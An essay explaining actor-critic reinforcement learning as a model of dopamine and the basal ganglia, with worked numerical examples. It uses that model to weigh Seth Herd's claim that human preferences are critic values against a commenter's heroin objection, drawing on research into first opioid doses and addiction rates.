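# Why the critic's reward estimate is not the same thing as an agent's preferences in actor-critic models of the brain

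## Reward, value and choice in actor-critic models of the brain

An actor-critic model describes a learner as two components. The critic learns to estimate how much future reward a situation will bring. The actor selects actions and learns from the errors in the critic's estimates. Barto, Sutton and Anderson published an early version in 1983 for reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how machines can learn by trial and error. In the 1990s neuroscientists began using the scheme to model the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions, and dopamine, a chemical messenger that acts on them.

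In 2023 Seth Herd proposed that human preferences are largely the critic's estimates. A commenter objected that heroin would excite his own reward system, although he does not prefer it. The dispute depends on what reward, value and preference mean. In the model they are different quantities, which occur in different places and change by different rules.

### The quantities and the rules that change them

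The reward signal, r, arrives when an outcome occurs and drives learning. In an artificial system, a programmer supplies it as a single number. Theorists assume that in a brain, largely innate circuits, called the reward circuitry, compute it from things such as sweetness and pain. The symbol r stands for the net effect of many systems that assess what is happening to the body, and no one nerve cell is likely to carry it.

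Reward often comes late. A chess player who loses at move forty gets no indication of which earlier move was the bad one, a difficulty that learning theorists call the credit assignment problem. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv (2008), in *Silencing the Critics*, compare the critic to a coach who can tell the player at once whether a move has improved the chances of winning. For that the coach needs an assessment of every position, and the critic's assessment is a number for each situation, its estimate or value V. Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, give the usual definition of the quantity that V is meant to match:

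V(s) = average of [ r now + γ · r one step later + γ² · r two steps later + … ]

Here s is the situation, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a unit of juice two steps away contributes 0.81. The average is over what the agent is likely to do from s onwards if it keeps behaving as it does now. V therefore depends on the agent's behavior as well as on the world, so a kitchen full of food has a low value for an animal that never opens the cupboard.

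If the estimates are right, the value of the present situation equals the reward that comes next plus the discounted value of the situation after it. Any discrepancy is the reward prediction error, written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The critic learns by adding a fraction of this error to V(now), so V(now) becomes V(now) + αδ, where α is the learning rate. It can do this before the game ends because it uses V(next) as an estimate of all the reward still to come.

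The actor holds other numbers, one for each action available in each situation. Textbooks call such a number an action preference and write it H. A formula called softmax converts the action preferences into probabilities:

probability of action a = e^H(a) ÷ (the sum of e^H(b) over every available action b)

These probabilities, for all situations, make up the policy, which alone determines how the agent behaves. After each action, the actor uses the same δ as the critic to change H(a), for the action just taken, to H(a) + αδ. Fuller versions of the algorithm scale this change by how improbable the action was and move H for the actions not taken in the opposite direction.

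### One unit of juice

Suppose a thirsty animal hears a tone and can either press a lever or wait. Pressing brings one unit of juice, and waiting brings nothing. The trial ends after either choice, so V(next) is zero. All the learned numbers start at zero, and the actor and the critic both have a learning rate of 0.1.

| Trial | Action | r | δ | V(tone) afterwards | H(press) | H(wait) | Probability of pressing next time |
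|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | press | 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 2 | press | 1 | 0.900 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0 | 0.547 |
| 3 | wait | 0 | −0.190 | 0.171 | 0.190 | −0.019 | 0.552 |

On the first press the juice is completely unpredicted, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and V rises from 0 to 0.1. On the second press the critic's prediction is already 0.1, so the error is 0.9 and V rises to 0.19. If the animal kept pressing, V would continue through 0.271 and 0.344 towards 1 and would pass 0.9 at the twenty-second press.

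H(press) and V have the same values for the first two trials but differ after the third, when the animal waits, gets nothing, and the error is −0.19. This error lowers both the critic's estimate for the tone and the actor's number for waiting. The actor's number for pressing stays the same, so the animal becomes slightly more likely to press even though the estimated value of the situation has fallen.

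In this simplified case, each error changes V and the preference for the action just taken by the same amount. V therefore always equals the sum of the two action preferences, but choice depends on their difference, which cannot be worked out from the sum alone. The equality requires a shared learning rate and a start from zero, and it does not hold in the fuller algorithms. Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, explain more generally that the critic updates V whichever action the agent selects, so V is an average for the situation and not an estimate for any particular action.

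Only differences between action preferences affect choice, so adding 1,000 to both H(press) and H(wait) leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Adding 1,000 to V also leaves the next choice unchanged, since V does not appear in the softmax formula, but the next press produces an error of about −999, which lowers V and almost eliminates pressing. Experience can show that V is wrong because V is a prediction in units of reward, but it cannot show that an action preference is too high, because an action preference does not predict anything. With long practice, V levels off near 1, while the gap between the two action preferences can keep growing, ever more slowly, for as long as the animal sometimes waits.

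In the standard vocabulary, therefore, the critic already has "values" and the actor has "preferences". This does not refute Herd, because "action preference" is a technical name for a number in a formula. A preference in the ordinary sense is what the whole agent favours over an alternative, and people disagree about which fact about the agent constitutes favouring it. But the division of roles in an actor-critic model does mean that the critic's estimate affects behaviour only through the errors that gradually retrain the actor.

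Mikhael and Bogacz also describe an "actor-only" framework, which connects learned values to choice more tightly. The agent stores an expected reward for each action and favours the action with the highest. These values determine the choice directly, so the claim that values are preferences would be much easier to defend in this framework.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

The main evidence that brains do anything of this kind comes from dopamine neurons. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded the firing of these neurons in monkeys as the animals learned that certain cues preceded reward. In 1996, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski showed that the brief changes in firing closely resembled δ.

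In the tone example, V(tone) is close to 1 after long training. Nothing predicts the tone, and the situation before it has a value near 0, so the error when it sounds is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 (with γ set to 1 for simplicity). The juice then arrives as predicted, and the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Dopamine neurons follow this pattern. At first they fire a burst when the juice comes. After training they respond to the cue and hardly at all to the juice, and when the juice fails to come their firing drops below its background rate. If a light regularly precedes the tone, the burst moves to the light. Lloyd and Dayan describe the same shift from reward to cue in measurements of dopamine concentration in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum.

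So a burst of dopamine is not the reward signal. Dopamine neurons barely respond to juice that the animal fully expects, even though r still equals 1, and a cue with no taste or calories can set off a large burst.

Experiments that control neurons with light have added causal evidence. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues triggered bursts in rats' dopamine neurons when an expected reward failed to arrive, and the rats kept responding when their responses would ordinarily have declined. This is the effect expected of a signal that trains behaviour. It does not show that natural bursts match δ exactly in size, and some later work suggests that dopamine may train actions without training values.

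The formula does not fully match the recorded firing. When a reward comes early, the simplest version of the model predicts a dip in firing when the reward was originally due, but recordings show none. Negative errors are also hard to represent, because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. Lloyd and Dayan cite evidence that the length of the pause in firing reflects the size of a negative error.

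Steadily rising dopamine signals, or ramps, are harder for the standard theory to explain. As rats run through a maze towards a reward, dopamine in the striatum climbs until they reach the goal, and it peaks at about the same level in short and long mazes. In a lever-pressing experiment, it began to rise shortly before the press. A rise that occurs on every trial is predictable, so learning should have transferred it to the earliest reliable cue. Lloyd and Dayan consider three explanations: that the critic is uncertain when the actor will act, that dopamine directly affects the process of deciding, and that it carries a signal governing how vigorously the animal moves. They conclude that the standard theory can account for the ramps with minor changes, but they do not settle what immediately causes the ramps. The second explanation would matter most for the relation between value and choice,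 because dopamine would then influence decisions as the animal makes them, as well as through learning.

### Where the critic and the actor might be

Dopamine neurons project densely to the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia. The leading proposals place both the actor and the critic in the striatum but disagree about which parts belong to each. One proposal divides the striatum into a lower (ventral) part and an upper (dorsal) part. The other separates the striosomes, small irregular patches scattered through the striatum, from the surrounding tissue, called the matrix.

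The older proposal came from Houk, Adams and Barto, who suggested in the mid-1990s that the striosomes predict reward, as a critic does, and that the matrix selects actions. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv recount that others later doubted, on anatomical grounds, that values in the striosomes could be used to compute the prediction error in the way the model requires, and that many researchers instead placed the critic in the ventral striatum and the actor in the dorsal striatum.

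O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004), in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, tested that version on people in a brain scanner. Participants chose between two abstract images, one of which brought fruit juice 60% of the time and the other 30%. They picked the better image about 1.9 times as often as the worse one, the sort of graded choice that softmax produces. In a control task, the computer chose and participants only indicated which image it had picked. This kept the reward predictions but removed the choice, so a critic should be at work in both tasks and an actor mainly in the first. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error in both tasks. Activity in the anterior caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, followed it only when participants chose for themselves, and no such effect appeared there in the control task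 even at a lenient statistical threshold.

This is good but indirect support for some division of labour. Both components receive δ, and the scans show where activity followed δ, not where the brain stores values or action preferences. O'Doherty and colleagues point out that their method was too coarse to distinguish striosomes from matrix, so the older proposal remained untested.

Atallah and colleagues (2007), in *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance*, found that in rats the ventral striatum was critical for learning a skill, while the dorsal striatum was important for performing it but not for learning it. They proposed calling the ventral region a "director". Their result fits poorly with the standard model, in which much of the learning happens through changes in the actor's connections.

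The striosome proposal has been hard to test because striosomes are irregular patches that are invisible without staining. Fujiyama, Takahashi and Karube (2015), in *Morphological elucidation of basal ganglia circuits contributing reward prediction*, review the anatomy, including their own tracing of single nerve cells. Every dopamine neuron they traced reached both striosomes and matrix, as the model requires if one error is to train two components. Striosomes also send fibres directly to the dopamine neurons, so a value computed there could enter the prediction error. However, they also report another laboratory's finding that striatal cells, including those in striosomes, make only very weak contacts with dopamine neurons, so these fibres may have little effect.

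Koszeghy and Passecker (2026), in *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, nevertheless favor striosomes as critic and matrix as actor. They cite the striosomes' direct projection to the dopamine neurons and recordings in which striosomes carry more information about expected outcomes than the matrix does. They also offer an explanation for the rival evidence. Striosomes make up a larger share of the ventral striatum than of the dorsal, so experiments comparing the two regions may unknowingly detect the difference between the compartments. Mikhael and Bogacz had already noted that the two mappings are related for this reason.

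The evidence is weakest for the matrix. Koszeghy and Passecker know of no direct experimental evidence that isolates its role in committing the animal to an action. They reason that because the matrix makes up 80 to 85% of the dorsal striatum, most recordings of dorsal cells during action must come from it. This inference is reasonable, but recordings that mix the two kinds of tissue cannot establish a difference between them.

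They also expect the division to recur in three regions of the striatum, which they associate with goals, strategies for reaching them, and single actions. They argue that goals and strategies have separate critics. Even the best strategy sometimes fails, so the predicted value of a strategy will often be lower than that of the goal it serves. If they are right, a brain has several critics, each with its own estimate, and anyone who equates preferences with the critic's estimate has to specify which critic they mean.

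The actor may also be divided. Mikhael and Bogacz review the Opponent Actor Learning model, in which one group of matrix cells learns a tendency to take each action and another learns a tendency to withhold it. Choice depends on the weighted difference between these tendencies, and the current level of dopamine shifts the weights. In such a model, a change in dopamine can alter what an animal chooses even when V and the learned tendencies stay the same.

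None of these proposals is well enough established for anyone to read V from a particular piece of brain tissue. But all of them separate learned predictions of reward from learned tendencies to act, so the distinction does not depend on which map of the striatum turns out to be right.

### Choice from stored numbers and choice by foresight

An actor that chooses by its action preferences does not predict the outcomes of its actions. Learning theorists call such choice model-free. This is a weakness when circumstances change. H(press) is high because pressing the lever has brought juice in the past. If the animal has just drunk its fill, H(press) is still as high as before, unless the animal has also practised with the lever when it was not thirsty. Model-based choice uses a world model, which is learned knowledge of what leads to what. The agent imagines pressing the lever, foresees juice,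 and evaluates the juice as it would be now, on a full stomach. Koszeghy and Passecker describe two features of such goal-directed behaviour. It responds to the current value of the outcome, and it can combine actions into sequences that the animal has never performed. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv connect the actor-critic scheme with habits and place its actor in the outer (dorsolateral) part of the dorsal striatum. They suggest that the inner (dorsomedial) part may support a second actor that uses expectations of specific outcomes. Animals and people make both model-free and model-based choices. The actor-critic equations do not specify what evaluates an imagined outcome, and the critic is one candidate.

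## The claim that preferences are critic values, and the heroin objection

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a 2023 essay on making AI systems safe, Seth Herd suggests that human "values" may be almost exactly what reinforcement learning calls values, the critic's estimates of the discounted sum of future rewards (V). In his view, people can attach a V to a wider range of things than other animals can, including ideas as well as the lights and tones to which a rat can attach one.

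Herd supposes, for example, that when people say they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers a release of dopamine. He calls this the extreme version of the hypothesis and applies it to everything people ordinarily call a preference, as well as to passing subgoals. On this account, a programmer decides to write a particular function because her critic gives that step a high value while she is trying to finish the program. Deeply held values and small steps like this one would lie on a single continuum.

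Taken literally, the freedom example describes the prediction error, not V. Suppose thinking of freedom raises a person's V from 0 to 0.8. With γ at 1, the error is 0.8 when the thought begins and zero while it lasts, so dopamine returns to its background level although V stays at 0.8. Herd uses "dopamine critic system" for both the estimates and the errors. But his definition of value fits V, and the hypothesis is more plausible if it is about V, since people do not stop valuing freedom once the thought of it is no longer new.

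Herd argues in part that people need such estimates to plan. Someone deciding whether to study medicine doesn't imagine every meal the salary will buy. Herd compares planning to a board game in which the player looks a few moves ahead and then judges the position, and he points out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, has a critic. He also cites the neuroscientist Read Montague, who argued in a popular 2006 book that people can turn almost anything into a source of reward. These points explain why a critic for abstract ideas would be useful. Herd turns to experiments for evidence that the brain has one.

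### Herd's evidence and its gaps

The best evidence comes from animals making simple predictions. Herd reports that a light that precedes food half the time sets off about half as much dopamine as a light that always precedes it. When the food comes, it also sets off about half the response that unexpected food would. The equations give the same result, since V(light) settles at 0.5, so the error is 0.5 at the light and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the food.

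For people, Herd cites research on money and reputation. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, 19 people earned money or acquired a good reputation while in a brain scanner, and both rewards activated overlapping parts of the striatum. Overlap doesn't show that the same neurons respond to both rewards, because one small region of a scan may contain two separate populations of neurons. *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards* (Wake and Izuma, 2017) therefore reanalysed the same data for patterns of activity, and found evidence of a shared code in areas including the left caudate nucleus.

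Herd describes this activity as matching the release of dopamine, but the scanner measures oxygen in the blood, so the match is an inference. The location of the activity also gives him little support, because he assigns the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, to the actor and places the critic mainly in the amygdala and related areas. On his account, the scans show at best that prediction errors reach the actor. A more recent study, *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, found the dorsal striatum active while people anticipated money or social reward, but mainly cortical areas active when they received it. The two kinds of reward may therefore share some but not all of their processing.

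The evidence on advance information is stronger because it comes from dopamine neurons. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) offered macaque monkeys varying amounts of water. The monkeys sought to learn the amount early, even though this did not get them more water, and the same neurons responded to the prospect of water and of information. A later review, *To know or not to know?*, reports that both monkeys and people want such information more when they are more uncertain. The neuron result suggests that the dopamine system can handle more than bodily needs.

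It is less clear why the information is valuable. *The value of what's to come* links people's liking for it to the pleasure of anticipating a reward, which the study treats as separate from the expected reward. In that experiment, activity in the midbrain regions that contain dopamine neurons followed errors in a prediction that combined the two. Herd could count anticipation as another kind of reward, but then merely thinking about the future would produce some reward, which would make a difficulty he raises himself more pressing.

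But a brain able to reward itself by thinking could think about freedom all day. Herd answers that the critic must learn to distinguish imagining freedom from planning something that will bring it about. He thinks this is feasible because rodents can learn that a red light predicts food except when a blue light comes on with it. One reader replied that this did not explain how a critic could tell reality from imagination, and doubted that any critic could remain stable without a firm basis in survival needs and social motives. Herd answered that experience corrects the critic, since someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat is hungry by evening. In the model's terms, the expected r does not arrive, δ is negative, and V falls. This works well for meat, but it is harder to see how it would work for freedom, where no particular reward is due at any particular time.

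Herd concedes that none of his evidence directly demonstrates the hypothesis. Researchers put electrodes into human brains only for medical reasons, and they have no recordings of animals thinking about abstract ideas. Some dopamine neurons fire in response to punishment. Herd has also found no hard evidence that social approval is innately rewarding. People may instead learn to value it because it tends to bring food and shelter.

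Herd also mentions that dopamine responses adjust to recent experience. Four food pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never received more than four, but only about 40% of that response in an animal that has recently received ten. Herd concludes that people do not maximise any single quantity. This adjustment also makes it hard to infer the strength of a preference from the size of a dopamine response, since an animal with the smaller response may still prefer four pellets to three.

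Herd does not discuss a more basic limitation. The monkeys sought the information, and people generally want money and a good reputation. If the critic's estimates normally agree with an agent's preferences, experiments like these cannot show whether the two are the same thing. Testing that requires a case in which they differ.

### The heroin objection

A commenter on the essay offered himself as such a case. Heroin would really excite his reward system, he wrote, and yet it would be wrong to say that he prefers it. It is convenient to call someone in this position, who has not taken heroin and does not want to, the never-user. The argument can then take the form of two premises and a conclusion:

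1. If the never-user took heroin, it would strongly excite his reward system.
2. The never-user does not act or plan in favour of heroin.
3. Therefore, the activity of his reward system or critic is not the same thing as his preferences.

The commenter accepts that the critic governs what the actor learns. But he argues that the whole agent, actor and critic together, may currently have no tendency to pursue something the critic would give a high reward estimate if it happened.

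The argument is incomplete because it compares what would happen if the never-user took heroin with what he does now. The commenter also has to assume that if preferences were the critic's activity, a person would already prefer anything that would activate his critic. Herd has no reason to accept this. Even if someone who has never heard of mangoes would certainly love them, no sensible theory of preference implies that he already prefers them.

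Heroin is a harder case for Herd than mangoes, though, because the never-user knows that people find it intensely pleasurable, and he can think about taking it. If the critic can attach a value to the idea of freedom, it can presumably attach one to the idea of heroin. So Herd needs to explain what that value is and why the never-user stays away.

### Three meanings of "reward estimate"

The commenter uses "reward system", "critic" and "reward circuitry" interchangeably. In his first comment, he says that heroin excites his reward system, then that it would excite the critic. In his second, he says that his "reward circuitry" would find heroin highly rewarding. But in an actor-critic model, the reward circuitry computes r and the critic learns V, and only V is an estimate. He says elsewhere that the critic begins without knowing what reward to expect. That is true of a component that learns,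 but innate circuits could respond to a first dose of heroin without having learned anything about it.

His phrase "the critic's reward estimate" could therefore refer to any of three quantities.

| Meaning | Symbol | When it exists | What the never-user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal heroin would produce | r | When the drug acts | No such signal, because he has not taken it |
| The critic's estimate now | V before any use | While he considers or encounters heroin | An estimate learned without taking the drug |
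| The critic's estimate after use | V after the drug has changed it | After one or more doses | No such estimate yet |

If the commenter means the signal that heroin would produce, his premise about the reward system is plausible, and he is right that the preferences of someone who has never used heroin are not that signal, since that person has never received it. But Herd did not claim that preferences are that signal.

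If the commenter means the critic's current estimate, his conclusion does contradict Herd, but he needs evidence that the critic in someone who has never used heroin already assigns it a high value. A strong response to the first dose would not be enough to show this, because the prediction error is largest when the critic expected little reward.

If the commenter means the critic's estimate after use, it is quite likely to be high, but the person has changed by then. He had no interest in heroin before he took it, and he may want it afterwards. A better counterexample, which the commenter doesn't use, would be a user whose critic assigns heroin a high value but who prefers to stop, because both would be true at the same time.

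He comes close to conceding Herd's claim about the present estimate, saying it may be fair to treat the critic's estimate as a measure of how good things are according to the person at that moment. But he still objects that this is surprisingly little help in giving AI systems human values.

### Herd's replies

Herd was at first unsure what the commenter meant and took him to be talking about instinct. He agreed that the critic does not determine all behaviour. For example, people blink when something flies at their eyes, and newborn babies probably salivate at the taste of sugar. Habits are another exception, since the critic may play a part only after a habitual action is over, or not at all. But he estimated that the critic governs the vast majority of what mammals do.

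He then described heroin itself as reputedly the most rewarding way to spend a stretch of time, but said that he avoids it because he does not want to live like the characters in *Trainspotting*, who steal to pay for their next dose. He claims that the critic gives a very low value to the life that would follow, and that this outweighs the pleasure. He does not claim that the critic gives a low value to the drug's immediate effect.

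The commenter answered that his avoidance of heroin is learned under the critic's influence, not instinctive. The critic has trained his actor in many situations, none of which involved taking heroin, and what the actor learned happens to generalise into avoiding it. If he tried the drug, the critic's response would contradict that behaviour. He concluded that anyone who examined his reward circuitry separately from the rest of his brain would lack information needed to learn his values. He wrote that the fact that he does not value heroin is in the actor, as would be the fact that he valued it if he became addicted.

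Herd thought they now largely agreed. In Herd's view, the actor controls much of behaviour, but it does what the critic trained it to do, so the critic is in charge "minus generalization errors".

The never-user's avoidance of heroin is a mistake only if it is judged by the response his critic would have after he tried the drug. Judged by what he wants from his life, avoiding heroin is the right choice and becoming addicted would be the mistake. Most people would agree. Calling the avoidance an error assumes that the critic's later response has more authority than the agent's present attitude, which the commenter denies.

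The actor and the critic also may not disagree at the time of the choice. Both have learned from the same prediction errors, and neither has any experience of heroin, so both have to generalise. The critic's current estimate of the drug may be as unfavourable as the actor's tendencies. The conflict the commenter describes is between the actor's current tendencies and the critic's later estimate.

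The critic trains the actor, but that doesn't make its estimates the same thing as preferences either. The training explains how the agent acquired its tendencies. It is a separate question whether those tendencies are the agent's preferences or only evidence of them.

### What remains in dispute

Herd and the commenter agree that the critic starts out knowing little and builds on a few innate rewards. They agree that its signals train the actor, which can then produce behaviour without consulting the critic. They also agree that some early rewards only steer an animal towards useful experiences, although the commenter goes further and says that evolution did not "expect" anyone to value these things for themselves. Herd accepts that the critic's estimates represent an adult's values only after all the systems have learned from one another for a long time.

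They still disagree about where the brain stores a learned value. The commenter says that an addict's new liking for heroin would be in the actor, not the critic. Herd expects to find it in both, and thinks the critic probably learns faster. The standard equations support Herd on the main point, because repeated doses that retrain the actor will normally retrain the critic too. But if "critic" means the innate reward circuitry, the commenter may well be right, because those circuits need not change when a person learns to like something. Herd gives no evidence that the critic learns faster, and under the equations either component could.

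The answer also depends on what counts as the actor. The never-user knows that heroin leads to withdrawal, probably from other people and from stories. In the textbook model, the actor holds only action preferences, so this knowledge has to be in a world model, which Herd admits he left out of his essay. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, Steve Byrnes, whose theory Herd considers consistent with his own, combines the actor with the world model in a "Thought Generator", which is roughly the cortex. If the whole Thought Generator counts as the actor, much of what keeps the never-user away from heroin is in the actor.

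The other disagreement concerns planning. Herd maintains that when people imagine an outcome before acting, the critic estimates how good it would be and then directly controls the decision. Someone who never thinks of withdrawal decides based on the critic's prediction that heroin will be wonderful, while someone who does think of it decides based on a rough sum that includes the critic's very negative estimate of withdrawal and degradation. Herd adds that the actor probably influences which consequences come to mind, so even on his account the critic does not determine the decision alone. He was not sure that this point was the source of the dispute, but it makes a large difference to the heroin example. If he is right about planning, someone who has never used heroin and refuses it after thinking it through is acting on his critic's estimates.

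## Whether the brain of someone who has never taken heroin rates it highly

The heroin objection contradicts Herd only if the critic in someone who has never taken heroin already assigns it a high value. A small worked example shows what the actor-critic equations imply about this. Whether the example applies to people depends on what a critic can learn from hearsay, how a first dose feels, and what opioids do to dopamine neurons.

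### Three heroin evenings in the model

Suppose an agent starts every evening at a choice point, C. It can read, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the evening, or it can go to a second situation, H, and take heroin, which brings a reward of 10. There is no discounting, and both learning rates are 0.1. The agent has read on many evenings and has never been to H, so V(C) is 1 and V(H) is still at its starting value of 0. The actor's action preferences are +3 for reading and −3 for heroin, which under softmax gives the agent a 1 in 404 chance of choosing heroin on any evening.

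Suppose that rare evening comes, and the agent chooses heroin again on the next two evenings. Each of the three evenings produces two errors, the first when the agent leaves C for H and the second later, when the drug acts.

| Heroin evening | Error on choosing heroin | Error when the drug acts | V(C) afterwards | V(H) afterwards | Action preference for heroin | Chance of choosing heroin next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
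| Start | – | – | 1 | 0 | −3 | 1 in 404 |
| 1 | −1 | +10 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −3.1 | 1 in 447 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +9 | 0.91 | 1.9 | −3.09 | 1 in 442 |
| 3 | +0.99 | +8.1 | 1.009 | 2.71 | −2.991 | 1 in 401 |

On the first evening, going to H counts as a loss. The agent gives up an evening worth 1 for a situation that the critic estimates at 0, so the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Then the drug acts, and the error is 10, which is large because the critic's estimate was so low.

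Before the first dose, the only high number in the model is the reward that heroin would deliver. The critic's estimate for heroin, V(H), is lower than its estimate for an evening with a book. The objection's premise that the brain rates heroin highly is therefore true if "reward estimate" means the signal heroin would produce, but false if it means the critic's estimate before use. If it means the critic's estimate after use, the premise becomes true after the second dose, when V(H) reaches 1.9.

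The first dose also makes the agent slightly less likely to choose heroin again, even though it gave the agent its largest reward ever. This is because each error in the simplest algorithm changes only the preference for the most recent choice. Many versions add an eligibility trace, a fading record of earlier choices that lets later errors change the preferences for those too. If the trace applied the full second error to the choice at C, the action preference for heroin would rise by 0.1 × (−1 + 10) = 0.9. The chance of choosing heroin would then be 1 in 165, so the agent would still read almost every evening.

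By the end of the third evening, the critic rates H at more than two and a half times the value of reading, but the agent is about as unlikely to go there as it was at the start. If something else kept sending it to H, heroin would become the more likely choice only after the 24th heroin evening. So the critic's estimate and the actor's preference can differ in roughly the way the commenter describes, but the difference appears after the agent has started taking the drug. This also somewhat supports Herd's guess that the critic learns faster, at least for a decision one step removed from the drug.

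The example assumes that V(H) starts at zero. That is a natural value for a situation an agent knows nothing about, but people who have never taken heroin have usually heard a lot about it.

### What a critic can learn from hearsay

Steve Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels nothing much either way when he imagines taking it. He also points out that people become addicted to cocaine by using it rather than by reading about it. In his theory, learned components called Thought Assessors do the critic's work by predicting bodily and emotional responses to whatever the person is thinking about. He infers that these assessors learn a great deal from direct experience of intense feelings and very little from hearsay or from papers on how cocaine binds to its targets in the brain.

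In the example, an agent's world model could include the fact that heroin brings a reward of 10 while V(H) stayed at 0. Byrnes thinks a person can even know about this mismatch without correcting it. The assessors' current estimate still determines whether the plan appeals to that person.

If Byrnes is right, the critic of someone who has never tried heroin does not predict a wonderful experience. This is a problem for the objection, and also for Herd's account of planning in the discussion of *Human preferences as RL critic values*, which assumed that the critic would predict one. Herd regards the two theories as consistent, but they differ on how highly this person's critic values heroin.

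Byrnes's evidence is one man's introspection about one drug, but brain scans offer some support. *Prelude to Passion* examined how cocaine users' brains respond to drug-related images shown too briefly for them to notice. It attributes the response to Pavlovian conditioning and notes that people who have never used cocaine do not respond to cocaine cues in this way. That is what we would expect if their critics gave the drug no special value. However, non-users might also not respond because they don't recognise the drug equipment in an image.

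Hearsay can change some learned evaluations. In 2001 Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might receive an electric shock when a square of a certain colour appeared. No shock came, but the square still made the volunteers' skin sweat and increased activity in the left amygdala, part of the region where Herd mainly locates the critic. If words can also change how the brain evaluates pleasures, hearing that heroin is wonderful could raise V(H), and hearing that it ruins lives could lower it.

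But most people have some idea of what a shock feels like, so the instruction connected a new signal with a familiar kind of harm. Someone told about heroin may have no comparable experience to connect it with. I don't expect hearsay to work as well in that case, though the fear experiment can't settle the question.

A critic could still rate heroin highly by generalising. A brain can't store a separate estimate for every possible situation, so it has to estimate new ones from features they share with old ones. Suppose a man once enjoyed a strong painkiller after an operation, and this adds 3 to his critic's estimate for heroin. His dislike of needles subtracts 2, and his associations with addiction subtract 5, for a total of −4. A second man liked the painkiller much more, so it adds 8. A friend offers him heroin to smoke, and he doesn't think about addiction, so nothing is subtracted. His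 critic rates heroin at 8 although he has never taken it. If he still didn't want it, he would be the counterexample the commenter needs.

Experiments show that a signal can gain value for rats even if it has never itself preceded a reward. In sensory preconditioning, rats first learn, without food, that one signal, A, comes before another, B. Then B comes before food. When A is later presented alone, rats typically look for food. *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight* used this procedure and found that a history of taking cocaine disrupted the effect. We cannot tell from the behaviour of ordinary rats whether the critic's stored estimate for A has risen or whether the rats work out, when A is presented, that A leads to B and B to food. In either case they need experience of B with food, and the equivalent for heroin would be experience of something similar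 to the drug.

Novelty could also raise the estimate. Programmers sometimes give unvisited situations a high starting value to encourage an agent to explore, and some dopamine neurons respond to new things. But novelty would raise the estimate for any untried food or unvisited town as much as for heroin.

No one has directly measured the critic's estimate for heroin in people who have never taken it. The estimate is probably neutral or negative in most people who have never taken any opioid, but it could well be high in someone who has enjoyed a similar drug.

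### What a first dose does

The premise seems easier to defend if it is about the reward that heroin would deliver, but both the pharmacology and reports of first doses complicate it.

The body quickly converts heroin into morphine and a related compound, which act on mu-opioid receptors. In the midbrain, many of these receptors are on cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons. Johnson and North showed in 1992, in slices of rat brain, that opioids make these cells less active, so the dopamine neurons fire more. Cocaine acts more directly, by blocking the protein that clears dopamine after its release.

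In the worked example, heroin delivered a reward, r, which produced the error, δ. But dopamine bursts correspond to δ itself, so a drug that releases dopamine neurons from inhibition can produce a positive error without first producing a reward. Heroin probably does both, since opioid receptors are also common in circuits that deal with pain and the pleasantness of food. The single figure of 10 doesn't separate these two effects, and the difference between them affects what the critic can learn.

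Researchers disagree about how much heroin's effect depends on dopamine. In 1984 Pettit and colleagues destroyed dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens of rats that had learned to inject themselves with drugs. The rats largely gave up cocaine but continued to take heroin. In 2005 Hnasko and colleagues found that mice unable to make dopamine still came to prefer a place where they had received morphine. But in 2018 Corre and colleagues reported that heroin activates dopamine neurons in mice and that inhibiting those neurons makes the drug less reinforcing. Dopamine may normally contribute a lot without being necessary. If so, a model that describes heroin only through dopamine errors leaves out part of what makes people take it.

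Healthy people do not reliably enjoy their first opioid. Lasagna, von Felsinger and Beecher gave small injections of several drugs to healthy young men and reported in 1955 that the men found heroin and morphine unpleasant more often than pleasant. They tended to like amphetamine instead. *Laboratory Evaluation*, a review of heroin's effects in animals and people, describes an experiment by Seevers and Pfeiffer in which 2 mg of heroin was "sometimes euphoric" for normal volunteers, and more so than morphine.

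More recently, Siri Leknes's group in Oslo found similar results in patients given an opioid, either remifentanil or oxycodone, shortly before surgery. The patients felt intoxicated within a minute or so and somewhat less anxious, but on average they did not feel better. Only a minority of those who had never taken an opioid before reported feeling better, and patients who had taken one before were more likely to do so.

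These studies do not reproduce what a heroin user does. Two milligrams is a small dose, an injection under the skin acts more slowly than one into a vein, and an operating theatre is not relaxing. A larger dose might please many of the same people. Mood ratings are also only indirect evidence about r. But if r includes nausea as well as pleasure, it may be low or even negative for some people the first time. The commenter is guessing when he says heroin would really excite his reward system, and he could be wrong.

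Most people who try heroin do not become dependent on it. In an American household survey that Anthony, Warner and Kessler analysed in 1994, about 23% of those who had ever used heroin had become dependent at some point. The figure was about 17% for cocaine and 32% for tobacco. Household surveys miss people who are in prison, homeless or dead, so the true figure for heroin may be higher. People who try heroin may also differ from those who refuse it, so someone who has never taken it cannot infer his own risk from the percentage.

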